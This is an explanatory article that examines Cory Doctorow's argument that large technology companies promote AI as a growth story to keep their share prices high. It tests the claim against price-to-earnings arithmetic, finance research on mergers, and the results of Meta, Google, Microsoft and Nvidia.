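# Cory Doctorow's growth-stock explanation of Big Tech's push for AI

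## Why a company gains from being valued as a growth stock

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction novelist, journalist and technology critic. He argues that the biggest technology companies push artificial intelligence (AI) largely because their share prices depend on the promise of growth that their existing businesses can no longer deliver. EFF's profile page, *Cory Doctorow*, lists him as a special advisor to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online. Many readers know him for the word "enshittification", his name for the way online platforms get worse as their owners squeeze more profit out of them, and the title of his 2025 book. His next book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out on June 23, 2026. He uses "reverse centaur" to mean a person whose job is to assist a machine. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice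 of the book, he treats claims that AI will transform work as a coded message to investors.

Doctorow's thesis is easiest to see with Google. The company has about 90% of the world's search market, so it cannot double its users. But its share price makes sense only if profits keep rising fast, and investors will sell if they stop expecting that. Google therefore needs a growth story, which is an account, true or false, of where its future growth will come from. Doctorow holds that the industry has told investors one such story after another, with AI following crypto and the metaverse. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, he places the AI boom in a lineage of "pump-and-dump swindles". He wrote in *How much (little) are the AI companies making?*, a June 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic, that the new business only has to look plausible until the next story comes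 along.

### From expected growth to a high share price, and back

A share is a slice of ownership in a company and a claim on its future profits. Investors compare shares by the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, which is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share, or how much they pay for each dollar of yearly profit. A growth stock has a high P/E because investors expect the company's profit to rise fast, while shares in a mature company, which they expect to grow slowly, trade at a lower P/E.

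Doctorow gave his main explanation of the mechanism in *Two weak spots in Big Tech economics*, published on Pluralistic in March 2025. He began by comparing Amazon, which then had a P/E of 37.65, with Target, an American chain of general stores, which had a P/E of 13.34. Investors were paying nearly three times as much for a dollar of Amazon's profit as for a dollar of Target's. He thought this was because they believed Amazon would keep growing.

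A high share price helps a company hire people and buy other businesses. If Target and Amazon want the same engineer, Target has to beat Amazon's offer with dollars, which it can get only from customers. Amazon can make much of its offer in new shares, which it creates, as Doctorow likes to put it, "by typing zeroes into a spreadsheet". It can bid for a supplier or a competitor in the same way. Three months later, he repeated the argument on Pluralistic using Tesla, at 118, and Ford, at 8.60, and added that a company can borrow against its shares if the seller wants cash. Easier hiring and takeovers help the company grow, and growth keeps the share price up.

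A company loses these advantages when investors decide that it has matured and mark its shares down to a mature company's P/E. In *Three more AI psychoses* (Pluralistic, March 2026), Doctorow says the executives leave first, since they take most of their pay in shares and are suddenly much poorer. The company then needs cash to replace them, because it can no longer use highly valued shares instead. The 2026 book calls a growth company's position "awfully nice" and "awfully precarious". Kilian's *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst* quotes these lines alongside Doctorow's account of the day in 2025 when Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value.

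In a June 2026 Salon interview, *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Doctorow dismissed as naive a slogan popular on the left, that endless growth is "the ideology of a tumor". A manager with no views about capitalism would still want investors to see a growth company, because the manager's savings and the firm's power to hire and buy depend on it. Doctorow calls this motive material, and he thinks the difference matters in practice, because people who blame bubbles on greed or ideology can only deplore them. He told Salon that the reasons behind bubbles are "totally rational" and that the public can therefore short-circuit them.

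### How much of a price rests on growth

A textbook formula gives a sense of the sums involved. Suppose that a company pays out a fixed share of its profit to its owners every year, that the profit grows at a steady rate for ever, and that investors require a certain yearly return for holding the stock. Then

P/E = payout share / (required return − growth rate)

With a payout share of 0.6 and a required return of 9%, the P/E is 0.6 / 0.02, or 30, if investors expect growth of 7%. If they expect 4%, it is 0.6 / 0.05, or 12. When their expectation falls from 7% to 4%, the share price falls by 60%, even though the company's profit hasn't changed.

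This formula is too simple to value a real company, since a company that grew at 7% forever would eventually outgrow the economy. But Doctorow is right that the P/E is sensitive to expected growth, and that this gives managers something to fear. His account leaves out the return investors require, which matters as much as growth does. If the required return rises from 9% to 10% while expected growth stays at 7%, the P/E drops from 30 to 20, so higher interest rates can lower a company's share price in a way that looks like investors have stopped expecting it to grow quickly.

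The other complication is that growth costs money. A company that pays out 60% of its profit reinvests the other 40%, and to grow at 7% a year it has to earn 17.5% a year on what it reinvests. If it earned only the 9% that investors require, its profit would grow by 3.6% a year and its P/E would be about 11. Reinvesting more would make its profit grow faster, but its P/E would still be about 11. Investors therefore have reason to pay extra for growth only if the company earns more than 9% on what it reinvests, and it has to persuade them of that too.

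Doctorow writes that when Amazon stops growing, its P/E should fall to about the level of Target's and its shares should lose two thirds of their value "on that day". A fall in the P/E from 37.65 to 13.34 would cut the share price by 65% if profit stayed the same, but the timing is doubtful, because growth can fade over years while profit keeps rising. If Amazon's profit first grew 2.8 times, which takes about seven and a half years at 15% a year, its P/E could fall to Target's level without the share price falling at all. Shareholders would still have earned nothing in that time, because Amazon pays no dividend. For them to earn 9% a year despite the same fall in P/E, profit would have had to grow by about 25% a year.

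The comparison with Target also suits Doctorow's argument. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Have We Been Partying Like It's 1999*, put the P/E of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about 30 in early 2025. Amazon's P/E was about a quarter higher than that, and Target's was less than half of it. But Walmart, which sells much the same goods as Target in similar stores, traded at close to 40 times its yearly profit when Doctorow was writing, slightly more than Amazon. Investors were not paying that price because they expected Walmart to become ten times its size.

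Doctorow also wrongly describes the ratio as the price of every dollar a company "brings in". A P/E measures price against profit, and most of what a retailer brings in goes to suppliers and staff. This slip understates his case, because the gap between the two companies is wider when measured by sales. On their 2024 accounts, the same share prices come to about $3.50 for each dollar of Amazon's sales and about 50 cents for each dollar of Target's.

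Profit is an unreliable denominator for a P/E. Tesla's profit roughly halved in 2024, which doubles a P/E if the share price stays the same, so part of the gap between Tesla's P/E and Ford's reflects a bad year. Unusual gains can also make a P/E look too low. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a calculation that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Nvidia booked $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, raising the earnings of the entire S&P 500 by about 12%. These were paper gains on assets that the companies could not easily sell. The blog objects that rising share prices raise reported profits, which then seem to justify the share prices. A P/E that looks reasonable on such profits is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the shares are fairly priced.

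### Whether shares work as money

The joke about typing zeroes leaves out the cost to existing shareholders, who own a smaller percentage of the company after each new share is issued. If a company with a billion shares at $100 each issues 100 million more to buy a start-up worth $10 billion, the old owners then hold ten elevenths of a business worth $110 billion. Their stake is worth $100 billion, the same as before, so they have paid full price for the start-up. The P/E ratio doesn't change this, because the new shares are worth $10 billion whether the stock trades at 38 times profit or at 13.

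Now suppose the company is really worth $50 a share, not $100. The combined business is then worth $60 billion, and the old owners' ten elevenths are worth about $54.5 billion, a gain of $4.5 billion. The start-up's sellers bear the loss, because they gave up $10 billion for shares worth about $5.5 billion. Issuing shares therefore works like printing money, as Doctorow describes, when the shares are overvalued, but not when the high P/E later turns out to be justified. Doctorow can reply that he is alleging overvaluation, but he then needs evidence for it beyond a high P/E.

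Even when a growth stock is correctly valued, paying with it has some lesser advantages. The company keeps its cash for other uses, and its profit per share can rise without either business improving. If a company with Amazon's P/E buys one with Target's and pays in shares, then for each dollar of profit it acquires, it issues shares that represent only about 35 cents of its own profit. The rise in profit per share helps a company that wants to look as if it is growing.

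Doctorow's weakest claim here is that Tesla can borrow against its shares at a rate "1,463% better" than Ford's. By his own figures, Tesla's P/E is 13.7 times Ford's, or 1,272% higher, and neither percentage describes the terms of a loan. Lenders care about how much the pledged shares would sell for and how volatile their price is, and Tesla's shares are more volatile than Ford's.

Pay in shares, by contrast, works much as Doctorow says, and it makes a fall in the share price worse for existing shareholders. If the price drops by 65%, a company must issue about 2.9 times as many shares to keep its staff grants at the same dollar value, which dilutes shareholders who have already lost most of the value of their holdings.

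### What finance research found

Economists worked out the takeover part of this argument two decades earlier. In *Stock market driven acquisitions*, Shleifer and Vishny (2003) built a mathematical model of mergers in which the stock market misprices companies and managers exploit this. In the model, overvalued firms use their shares to buy less overvalued ones, which benefits the buyers' long-term shareholders, as in the example of the $100 share. *Direct Evidence on the Market-Driven Acquisitions Theory* looked for this pattern in more than 3,000 actual mergers between 1981 and 2001, and found that the buyers were overvalued on average, and much more so than the companies they bought.

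*Market Valuation and Merger Waves* (Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan, 2004) points out that sellers should not be eager to take overpriced stock, but shows how they might rationally do so when the market misprices both companies in a deal. In a boom, a seller cannot easily tell how much of a generous offer reflects the market's general optimism. An engineer choosing between a job offer that pays in Amazon shares and one that pays in cash from Target is in the same position, and can discount the shares if they look overpriced.

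The academic work closest to Doctorow's argument is Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, published in 2005 after the collapse of the dot-com and telecoms boom. Jensen, a Harvard economist who studied conflicts between managers and owners, defined an overvalued share as one whose price the company cannot justify by its performance, except by luck. Managers come to realise this and know that the market will punish them when it finds out, so they begin to do things that look like growth. They buy companies with their overvalued shares, spend cheap capital on risky projects that investors like, and in the end some falsify the accounts. Jensen guessed that Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, was really worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion, and argued that its managers destroyed that $30 billion while trying to defend the other $40 billion.

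Jensen took his numbers from work by Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz, who added up the change in acquiring companies' market value over the three days around each takeover announcement. Between 1998 and 2001 the acquirers lost $240 billion, against $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. The losses were concentrated in 87 deals that each cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion. The buyers in those deals were more highly valued than other acquirers, and they financed 71.6% of the price with shares, compared with 35.2% for other acquirers in those years. They lost $2.31 of market value for every dollar they spent. Overpaying cannot explain a loss larger than the price, so investors must have lowered their opinion of the buyer itself, as one would expect if a takeover revealed that the buyer's own growth was running out.

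This evidence supports Doctorow's account of what managers do more than his claim that their companies benefit. Jensen compared a high share price to heroin, which feels good at first and is ruinous later. His main example was Nortel, a Canadian telecoms manufacturer that spent more than $33 billion on 19 companies between 1997 and 2001, much of it in shares, and then wrote off most of them. Jensen estimated that Nortel's long-standing owners lost $44.5 billion, which suggests that overvalued shares are not a dependable advantage. The evidence comes from a single boom, though, and he conceded that the acquirers' deals before the disastrous ones may have created real value.

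He also cited a survey of 401 finance chiefs, 80% of whom said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance if the quarter's profit looked likely to miss its target. Fear of the stock market can therefore lead a company to spend less on its future as well as more.

The arithmetic partly supports Doctorow's description of growth investors as "twitchy, hair-trigger types". Across companies in general, Jensen reported that shares outperformed those of similar-sized companies by 5.5% in a quarter when profit beat analysts' forecasts, and underperformed by 5.04% when profit fell short, so the gains and losses were nearly equal. But a growth stock falls further than a mature one when investors lower their growth expectations by the same amount. In the formula above, if they cut the growth they expect from 7% to 6%, the P/E drops from 30 to 20 and the share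 loses a third of its price. A cut from 4% to 3% takes a mature company's P/E from 12 to 10, and its share loses a sixth.

### Facebook's fall in February 2022

Doctorow's most detailed example is Facebook's parent company, Meta, whose shares fell 26% on February 3, 2022. Press estimates of the lost market value ranged from about $230 billion to $250 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. On Pluralistic, Doctorow attributes the fall to weak growth, specifically in the United States, where a user is worth far more to advertisers than users elsewhere.

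The results Meta had published the evening before partly support Doctorow's explanation. Facebook's daily users had slipped from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion, the first quarterly decline in its history. In the United States and Canada, they fell from 196 million to 195 million, about where they had been for a year. But the announcement also contained plenty of other bad news. Quarterly profit was down 8%, and Meta forecast revenue growth of between 3% and 11% for the following quarter, after 37% in 2021. Apple had started to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people, which made Facebook's targeted advertising less effective, and Meta's finance chief expected this to cost about $10 billion in 2022. Users were moving to TikTok, and Reels, the short videos Meta was using to try to win them back, earned less from advertising than the older parts of the app. The metaverse was Meta's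 growth story at the time, but the division building it had lost about $10 billion in a year, and the story did not visibly support the share price.

Investors had not been paying an extravagant price either. Based on its 2021 profit, Meta's P/E was about 23 before the fall and 17 after it. In the formula above, with the same payout and required return, cutting expected growth by less than one percentage point is enough to produce that drop. The episode supports Doctorow's argument in that a small change in expectations can erase a quarter of a trillion dollars in market value, but it did not require investors to move Meta all the way from "growth" to "mature".

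Meta's shares, which had stood at $323 before the announcement, fell further, to below $90 in November 2022. Rising interest rates dragged down most technology stocks that year, and Meta's revenue shrank slightly. If a fallen share price sets off a spiral of departures and decline, it could have done so at Meta. The company's workforce did shrink, but mainly because Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts. By January 2024 the shares had passed their 2021 peak. Ed Zitron, a critic whose figures on AI spending Doctorow has used, claimed in 2024 that Meta was dying. To check this claim, the programmer and writer Dan Luu set out the company's results in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Revenue grew by 16% in 2023, to $135 billion, by 22% in each of the next two years, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Operating profit rose from $47 billion in 2023 to $83 billion in 2025.

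## How AI followed crypto and the metaverse as the growth story

A company that already has nearly everyone as a customer can grow by getting more money from the same people or by entering another market. Doctorow thinks Google has tried both. He told a Penn State podcast on news literacy that Google became alarmed in 2019 because its growth was slowing, which he attributed to people already searching for most of what they would ever search for. He says Google then made its results worse so that people would search several times and see more advertisements. Emails from the US government's antitrust case show executives worrying about a shortfall in searches, but Google denies that it degraded the results on purpose. Doctorow considers the gains from this strategy small. Investors who want a company worth trillions to double in size need to hear about a new market.

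In a March 2026 essay on Pluralistic, Doctorow described the growth stories in order. At first, he wrote, the big companies claimed that they were about to take each other's markets. Google would beat Facebook with Google Plus, the social network it opened in 2011, and Facebook would beat YouTube with its "pivot to video", a mid-2010s push to fill users' feeds with video. Investors could look up how much a rival's market was worth in its quarterly reports, but the rival would loudly dispute that it was going to lose.

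So the companies moved on to markets that did not exist yet: crypto, web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains, the shared ledgers that crypto runs on) and the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Nobody could say how big these markets would be. Doctorow sees this as a weakness of the growth stories but also a strength, because nobody could say the markets would be small either, and there were no incumbents to object.

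In Doctorow's sequence of growth stories, AI is the one that came to need more money than its first backers could supply. Venture capitalists and the tech companies themselves paid for it at first, but its promoters now want the public's pension savings too. He says they rely on a "Byzantine premium", the extra that people will pay for an investment too complicated for them to understand. Even losses help the promoters, because investors who believe the payoff will be some multiple of the money put in see a larger outlay as a sign of a larger payoff. He calls this the same con the industry has run since its returns began to taper off.

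### The wage bill as a market

Doctorow told Salon that AI is the biggest tech bubble so far because its promoters promise to replace labour. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington in December 2025, he said the promoters' pitch is that an AI does your job and your boss fires you, keeps half of your salary and pays the other half to the AI company.

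Doctorow gives the example of a salesman who tells a hospital chain's chief executive to dismiss nine out of ten radiologists, which saves $20 million a year. The AI company gets $10 million of that and the chain keeps the rest. The remaining radiologists check the machine's diagnoses at a pace no human can sustain, and take the blame when it misses a tumour. Doctorow does not think AI can do the radiologists' work, but the sale only requires the chief executive to believe it can, and Doctorow thinks employers badly want to believe that.

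This makes AI a better growth story than the metaverse, but the reason doesn't fit well with Doctorow's sequence. He had said that speculative markets were useful because nobody could measure them, and wages are easy to measure. In that respect the AI pitch resembles the old plan to take Facebook's business, except that the workers whose pay is at stake, unlike Facebook, have no earnings calls where they can tell investors why the plan will fail.

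### Where the $13 trillion comes from

In the same lecture, Doctorow called the salary-splitting bargain the "$13T growth story" that Morgan Stanley was telling. The bank's figure is instead an estimate of how much AI could add to the market value of the S&P 500. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025) estimates that the companies in the index would together gain about $920 billion a year if they all fully adopted AI, with $490 billion coming from software agents and $430 billion from robots and other machines with AI in them. The analysts estimated that gains of this size could eventually raise the index's market value by $13 trillion to $16 trillion, or 24% to 29%.

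The $13 trillion is therefore the low end of a possible rise in the total value of shares, at about $14 for each dollar of yearly gain. It is not a wage bill or money that AI companies would receive. The rise would be in the shares of companies that use AI, and the bank saw particular potential in retail, property and transport. It expected a smaller effect in hardware and semiconductors, so its forecast is a weak basis for a growth story about a chip maker.

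The estimate does have a connection to wages. Fortune (2025) reported that $920 billion equals 41% of what S&P 500 companies spend on pay, which implies total pay of about $2.2 trillion. Axios' *AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds* (2025) presented the sum as savings that could come from employing far fewer people, which is close to Doctorow's reading. But Fortune's account includes new revenue from employees who move to more valuable work, and Morgan Stanley thought AI could raise employment overall. Axios also noted that the figure is net of the estimated cost of adopting AI. If that cost includes what customers pay for AI, the figure already excludes the AI company's half of the salary.

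A corrected version would still support the pitch. If customers paid AI companies half of a $920 billion annual gain, the companies would collect $460 billion a year, more than Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

Doctorow used the $13 trillion figure twenty months before Morgan Stanley's estimate. In December 2023, he called the question of whether enough customers would pay for large AI models "the 13 trillion dollar question." He gave no source. He may have had in mind the consultancy McKinsey's 2018 forecast that AI could add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, or he may just have been inflating the old phrase "the 64,000-dollar question."

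### AI buttons and usage figures

*AI and the fatfinger economy*, an essay Doctorow published in May 2025, argues that companies put AI where people will trigger it by accident, so that they can report the use to investors as a sign that the growth story is coming true. His examples come mostly from Google. On Android phones, the swipe that used to switch between apps had begun to open an AI, and dismissing it took several taps. Google chooses its own measures of success, such as how often people press the AI button and how long they stay afterwards, including the time they spend trying to close it. Doctorow later listed this practice among the ways AI companies "juke the stats" on adoption.

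Doctorow takes Google Plus as the precedent. By his account, Google tied bonuses to how much Google Plus activity each division generated, so every product team had a reason to add Google Plus buttons whether or not they helped anyone. Press reports in 2011 described a milder scheme, in which a quarter of each employee's bonus depended on how well Google as a whole did in social networking. That would still have given many employees a financial interest in Google Plus.

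In July 2025 Alphabet told investors that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, had more than two billion monthly users. Google shows the summaries automatically, so it is hard to know how many users wanted them. Microsoft reported 800 million monthly users of AI features across its products in the same month.

It is much harder to show that the companies built the features to improve the figures. Google had good reason to fear that people would take their questions to ChatGPT instead. Microsoft raised the price of its consumer Office subscription by $3 a month in January 2025 when it added its AI assistant, Copilot, so the feature brings in money as well as users. An internal memo about AI, like the one on Google Plus bonuses, would make Doctorow's account of the motive much stronger, but he does not cite one.

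### How the argument developed

Doctorow compared AI with crypto before he had the growth-stock explanation. In March 2023 he published a blog post titled *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*. That December, in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, a column for the science fiction magazine Locus, he asked what the AI bubble would leave behind when it burst. The dotcom bubble had left cheap servers and many young people who had learned to program. WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed in a fraud, left optical fibre in the ground. Crypto left bad digital art and a few programmers trained in Rust, a secure programming language. He expected AI to leave small models that run on ordinary computers, and he doubted that the large ones would earn enough to cover their running costs.

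The column already discusses radiologists and says that companies will buy AI to fire people. It doesn't explain why rich and profitable companies would need a bubble.

In a March 2025 Pluralistic essay comparing Amazon with Target, Doctorow listed the metaverse, cryptocurrency and AI as three growth stories. He noted that promoters of all three answered critics by saying that people had once laughed at the web. He replied that people had also doubted the Segway.

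*The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (Doctorow, 2025) describes a lecture Doctorow had just given at Cornell, his first speech about AI. By then his list of growth stories had grown to include the pivot to video and ended with "super-intelligence", which he treated as a new story after AI. In the lecture he also connected the two halves of his argument, saying that saturated companies need a growth story and that the promise of replacing workers provides it. He made the same case at the University of Washington that December, with the split salary and the $13 trillion figure. By spring 2026 he was calling AI the biggest bubble in history, worse than the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

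In his 2026 book's introduction, which Macmillan has put online, Doctorow adds an earlier example. He writes that the companies now leading the AI bubble made their billions by persuading advertisers that they had something like a mind-control ray. This comparison is looser than the others because the people he says the companies fooled were customers, not shareholders, and online advertising went on to earn enormous profits.

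### What the companies did about crypto and the metaverse

Meta fits the sequence best. In 2019, when it was still called Facebook, it announced a digital currency called Libra. Regulators opposed it, and in January 2022 the project's backers sold what remained to a Californian bank for about $182 million. By then the company had renamed itself after the metaverse. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds, lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025, according to Meta's accounts. Evans (2026) puts Meta's metaverse spending so far at about $100 billion.

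Google and Microsoft did far less. Alphabet joined funding rounds for blockchain companies in 2021 and 2022 that raised about $1.5 billion from all investors combined. Microsoft shut down its blockchain service for businesses in 2021. When it agreed to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion in January 2022, it told investors that the deal would provide "building blocks for the metaverse", but Activision was a profitable maker of ordinary video games. Microsoft also paid in cash rather than with its highly valued shares.

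Nvidia fits Doctorow's explanation less well, because it made real money from crypto and kept quiet about it. Cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of its graphics cards in 2017. In 2022 the company paid $5.5 million to settle a complaint by the US securities regulator that it had not told investors how much of its growth came from miners. If investors had rewarded any mention of crypto, Nvidia would have had good reason to publicize those sales.

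The metaverse did little to support even Meta's share price. In October 2022 Altimeter, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cap its metaverse spending at $5 billion a year. When Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2025 that Meta was planning deep cuts to its metaverse budget, the shares rose by more than 3%. Mark Zuckerberg could ignore investors' complaints because his special class of shares gives him a majority of the votes. He said he was spending the money because Apple and Google control the phones his apps run on, and he did not want them to control the next device as well.

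Doctorow said in Washington that he was not accusing tech bosses of making bets they did not plan to win. In his account, they would have welcomed a working metaverse, but keeping investors convinced mattered more. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sincere bet from a growth story. Meta's metaverse spending looks more like a sincere bet, though, because the company kept it up for years after investors had made clear that they wanted it to stop.

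Doctorow's best-known number about the metaverse is wrong. In the March 2025 essay he wrote that Facebook had spent $1.2 billion on a metaverse product with only 32 users, and linked to a page about Decentraland, a virtual world that Facebook neither built nor owned. The $1.2 billion was roughly Decentraland's market value in October 2022. News reports at the time gave a count of 38 users in a day, which included only people who had made a blockchain transaction. Decentraland said it had about 8,000 daily visitors. Facebook's own virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had a little under 200,000 monthly users that autumn, according to documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Doctorow's spending figure was also far too low, since Reality Labs lost $13.7 billion in 2022 alone. The correct numbers would still have supported his argument.

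The order of events is also a problem for Doctorow's explanation. Google's revenue grew by 29% in 2011, the year it opened Google Plus, and Facebook's grew by 54% in 2016, during the pivot to video, so neither company was short of growth when it told these early growth stories. Google's revenue has risen about twelvefold since 2010 while its share of search has stayed near 90%. The companies also took up AI before the metaverse failed. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The main change after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 was that AI became more prominent in what they told investors.

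The list's most serious weakness is that it omits cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power. Cloud computing was also a speculative new market when Amazon entered it in 2006, and it brought the company about $108 billion of revenue in 2024. Every item before AI on Doctorow's list failed, which makes AI look like the next failure. With cloud computing included, the industry's record is mixed, and AI's place in the sequence is weak evidence of how it will turn out.

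### What a new name can do to a share price

The evidence is stronger for Doctorow's claim that investors will pay for a label. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement of the name change, and the gain was similar regardless of how much business a company did online. In 2005, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found that the effect reversed after the crash, when companies that dropped "dotcom" from their names gained about 64% over sixty days.

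In December 2017, a soft drinks maker called Long Island Iced Tea announced that it would become Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. Nasdaq delisted them the following year. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), by Stephanie Cheng and colleagues, looked at the first official filings in which companies mentioned blockchain. When a company's blockchain plans were vague, its share price jumped and then lost the gain within about a month.

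Most of these companies were small, and few analysts followed them. Investors watch the largest technology companies far more closely, and Facebook, one of those, tried the same thing when it became Meta on October 28, 2021. Its shares rose about 1.5% that day. Their record fall came a little over three months later.

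## How the explanation fits Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia

In June 2025 Doctorow listed the largest technology companies' AI spending and revenue on Pluralistic, using figures that Ed Zitron had collected. Microsoft was spending $80 billion that year and expected $13 billion of AI revenue, $10 billion of it from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Meta was spending $72 billion and had at most $600 million of sales, from smart glasses. Google was spending $75 billion and would not disclose its AI revenue. With Amazon included, spending totaled $327 billion and revenue $18 billion. Doctorow noted that the smart watch business was larger, at $32 billion.

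Most of this was capital spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips, and it has roughly doubled since. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion in 2026, according to 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*, and EconoTimes' *Meta's $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts' Average* (2026) gives at least $135 billion for Meta. Alphabet forecast between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cory Doctorow puts AI revenue at $50bn against $1tn of spending*. Rijo also notes that Microsoft's AI revenue had reached a yearly rate of $37 billion by April 2026, nearly three times the figure on Doctorow's list.

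### Microsoft and OpenAI's computing bill

Doctorow says the $10 billion from OpenAI was Microsoft's own money coming back. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion since 2019, much of it as credit to spend on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. When OpenAI trains a model on Azure, Microsoft records the credit OpenAI uses as revenue. Microsoft has paid for the servers and holds a stake in OpenAI, but no outside customer has paid anything. Microsoft's accounts also include its share of OpenAI's losses, but these appear below operating profit, where fewer people look. In the September quarter of 2025, Microsoft's investments in OpenAI reduced its net profit by $3.09 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

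This revenue deserves suspicion, but credits can account for it only for a limited time. Spending $10 billion a year, OpenAI would use up $13 billion in credits in sixteen months, and would then have to pay with money from its customers or other investors. Even if OpenAI still supplied ten thirteenths of Microsoft's AI revenue in April 2026, revenue from other customers would have grown from $3 billion to about $8.5 billion a year.

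Microsoft still depends heavily on OpenAI. In January 2026 it disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue. That backlog had grown to $677 billion by September, and Microsoft can collect much of it in full only if OpenAI is able to pay.

The older parts of Microsoft look much like the saturated company Doctorow describes. In the September quarter of 2026, revenue from Windows and devices fell by 22%. Growth in the number of business subscriptions slowed from 7% to 5%, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). So Microsoft did need a new source of growth, and it found one that customers pay for in Azure, which grew by 48%, to $33.2 billion. Microsoft's total revenue grew by 19%.

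Microsoft's stock was not unusually expensive relative to its profit. The company's market value was about $4 trillion in mid-October, or 27 times its annualized profit for the September quarter. Krugman's figure for the S&P 500 in early 2025 was about 30 times profit.

### Google's search results and Google's revenue

Doctorow's case against Google begins with market saturation, when a firm already has nearly all the customers it can get. In *The Internet Got Ensh**ified*, an episode of the podcast News Over Noise, he traced Google's response to a 2019 fight between Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran advertising, and Ben Gomes, who ran search. In his telling, Raghavan wanted to make the results worse so that people would search more, and Gomes lost the fight and was removed as head of search.

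The emails, which come from the US Justice Department's antitrust case, show that in February 2019 Google declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was falling short of its target. Gomes complained that search was getting "too close to the money". He also warned that the number of searches was a bad target, because Google could easily raise it by harming users, for example by switching off spelling correction. Doctorow describes a very similar plan, but Gomes gave it as an example of what Google should not do. None of the emails that Doctorow and Zitron rely on contains an order to do it.

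Google replied in 2024 that Zitron's version was "baseless speculation". It said that the March 2019 search update he suspected was meant to improve results and that its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results. In the antitrust case that year, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He cited a 2020 internal study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The study is good evidence that Google could have degraded search without losing revenue, though only weak evidence that it chose to do so.

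Doctorow also cites Kagi, a small search engine that charges $10 a month and buys much of its index from Google. He argues that if a handful of engineers can get better results from Google's own index, Google must be choosing to give worse ones. Kagi, however, sells no advertising, and few spammers target it. Its success suggests that advertising makes search worse, but doesn't show that Google wanted people to search twice.

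Google's search revenue has kept growing even though its user base is saturated. It rose by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.4 billion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked on 8% more advertisements and that each click cost advertisers 4% more, which together account for the whole increase. Some of the price rise may reflect monopoly power, since a Google executive testified in 2023 that the company sometimes raised advertising prices by 5% without telling advertisers. But two thirds of the growth came from extra clicks. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and credited AI, whereas Doctorow had said that people already searched for everything they were ever going to search for.

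Google's cloud business grew much faster. Its revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud computing supplied about three fifths of Alphabet's revenue growth. But some of the cloud business's largest customers are AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake, so part of the doubt about Microsoft's revenue also applies to Google's cloud revenue.

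Alphabet's spending also exceeded the cash its business generated. Its capital spending hit a record $51.4 billion in the quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Net profit fell by 24% because Alphabet's investments in other companies lost $8.7 billion, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. Without those gains and losses, and allowing for tax, profit would have risen by about a quarter. A P/E based on the reported profit would therefore be misleadingly high.

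### What AI has done for Meta's advertising

Doctorow's list includes only smart-glasses revenue as a return on Meta's AI spending. It omits advertising, though Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. In July 2025 Meta said that, by its own measurements, a new AI model had raised the rate at which advertisements led to purchases and other responses by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Meta's revenue is running at about $258 billion a year, nearly all from advertising, so even a 5% improvement would bring in around $13 billion.

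Meta (2026) reported that revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter, to $64.6 billion. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) adds that the number of users and the number and price of advertisements all rose. It is hard to say how much of this growth came from AI. Meta was using machine learning to rank advertisements long before ChatGPT, and much of the new spending is going towards a separate goal, which Mark Zuckerberg calls "personal superintelligence". A $13 billion gain in advertising would not justify $135 billion of spending in one year.

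The costs now show in the accounts. Meta's quarterly expenses rose by 68% and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%, although legal settlements caused much of the change. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) put one settlement, with nearly all US states, at $18 billion. A P/E based on that quarter would be meaningless, as would one based on the same quarter of 2025, when a one-off tax charge took most of Meta's profit.

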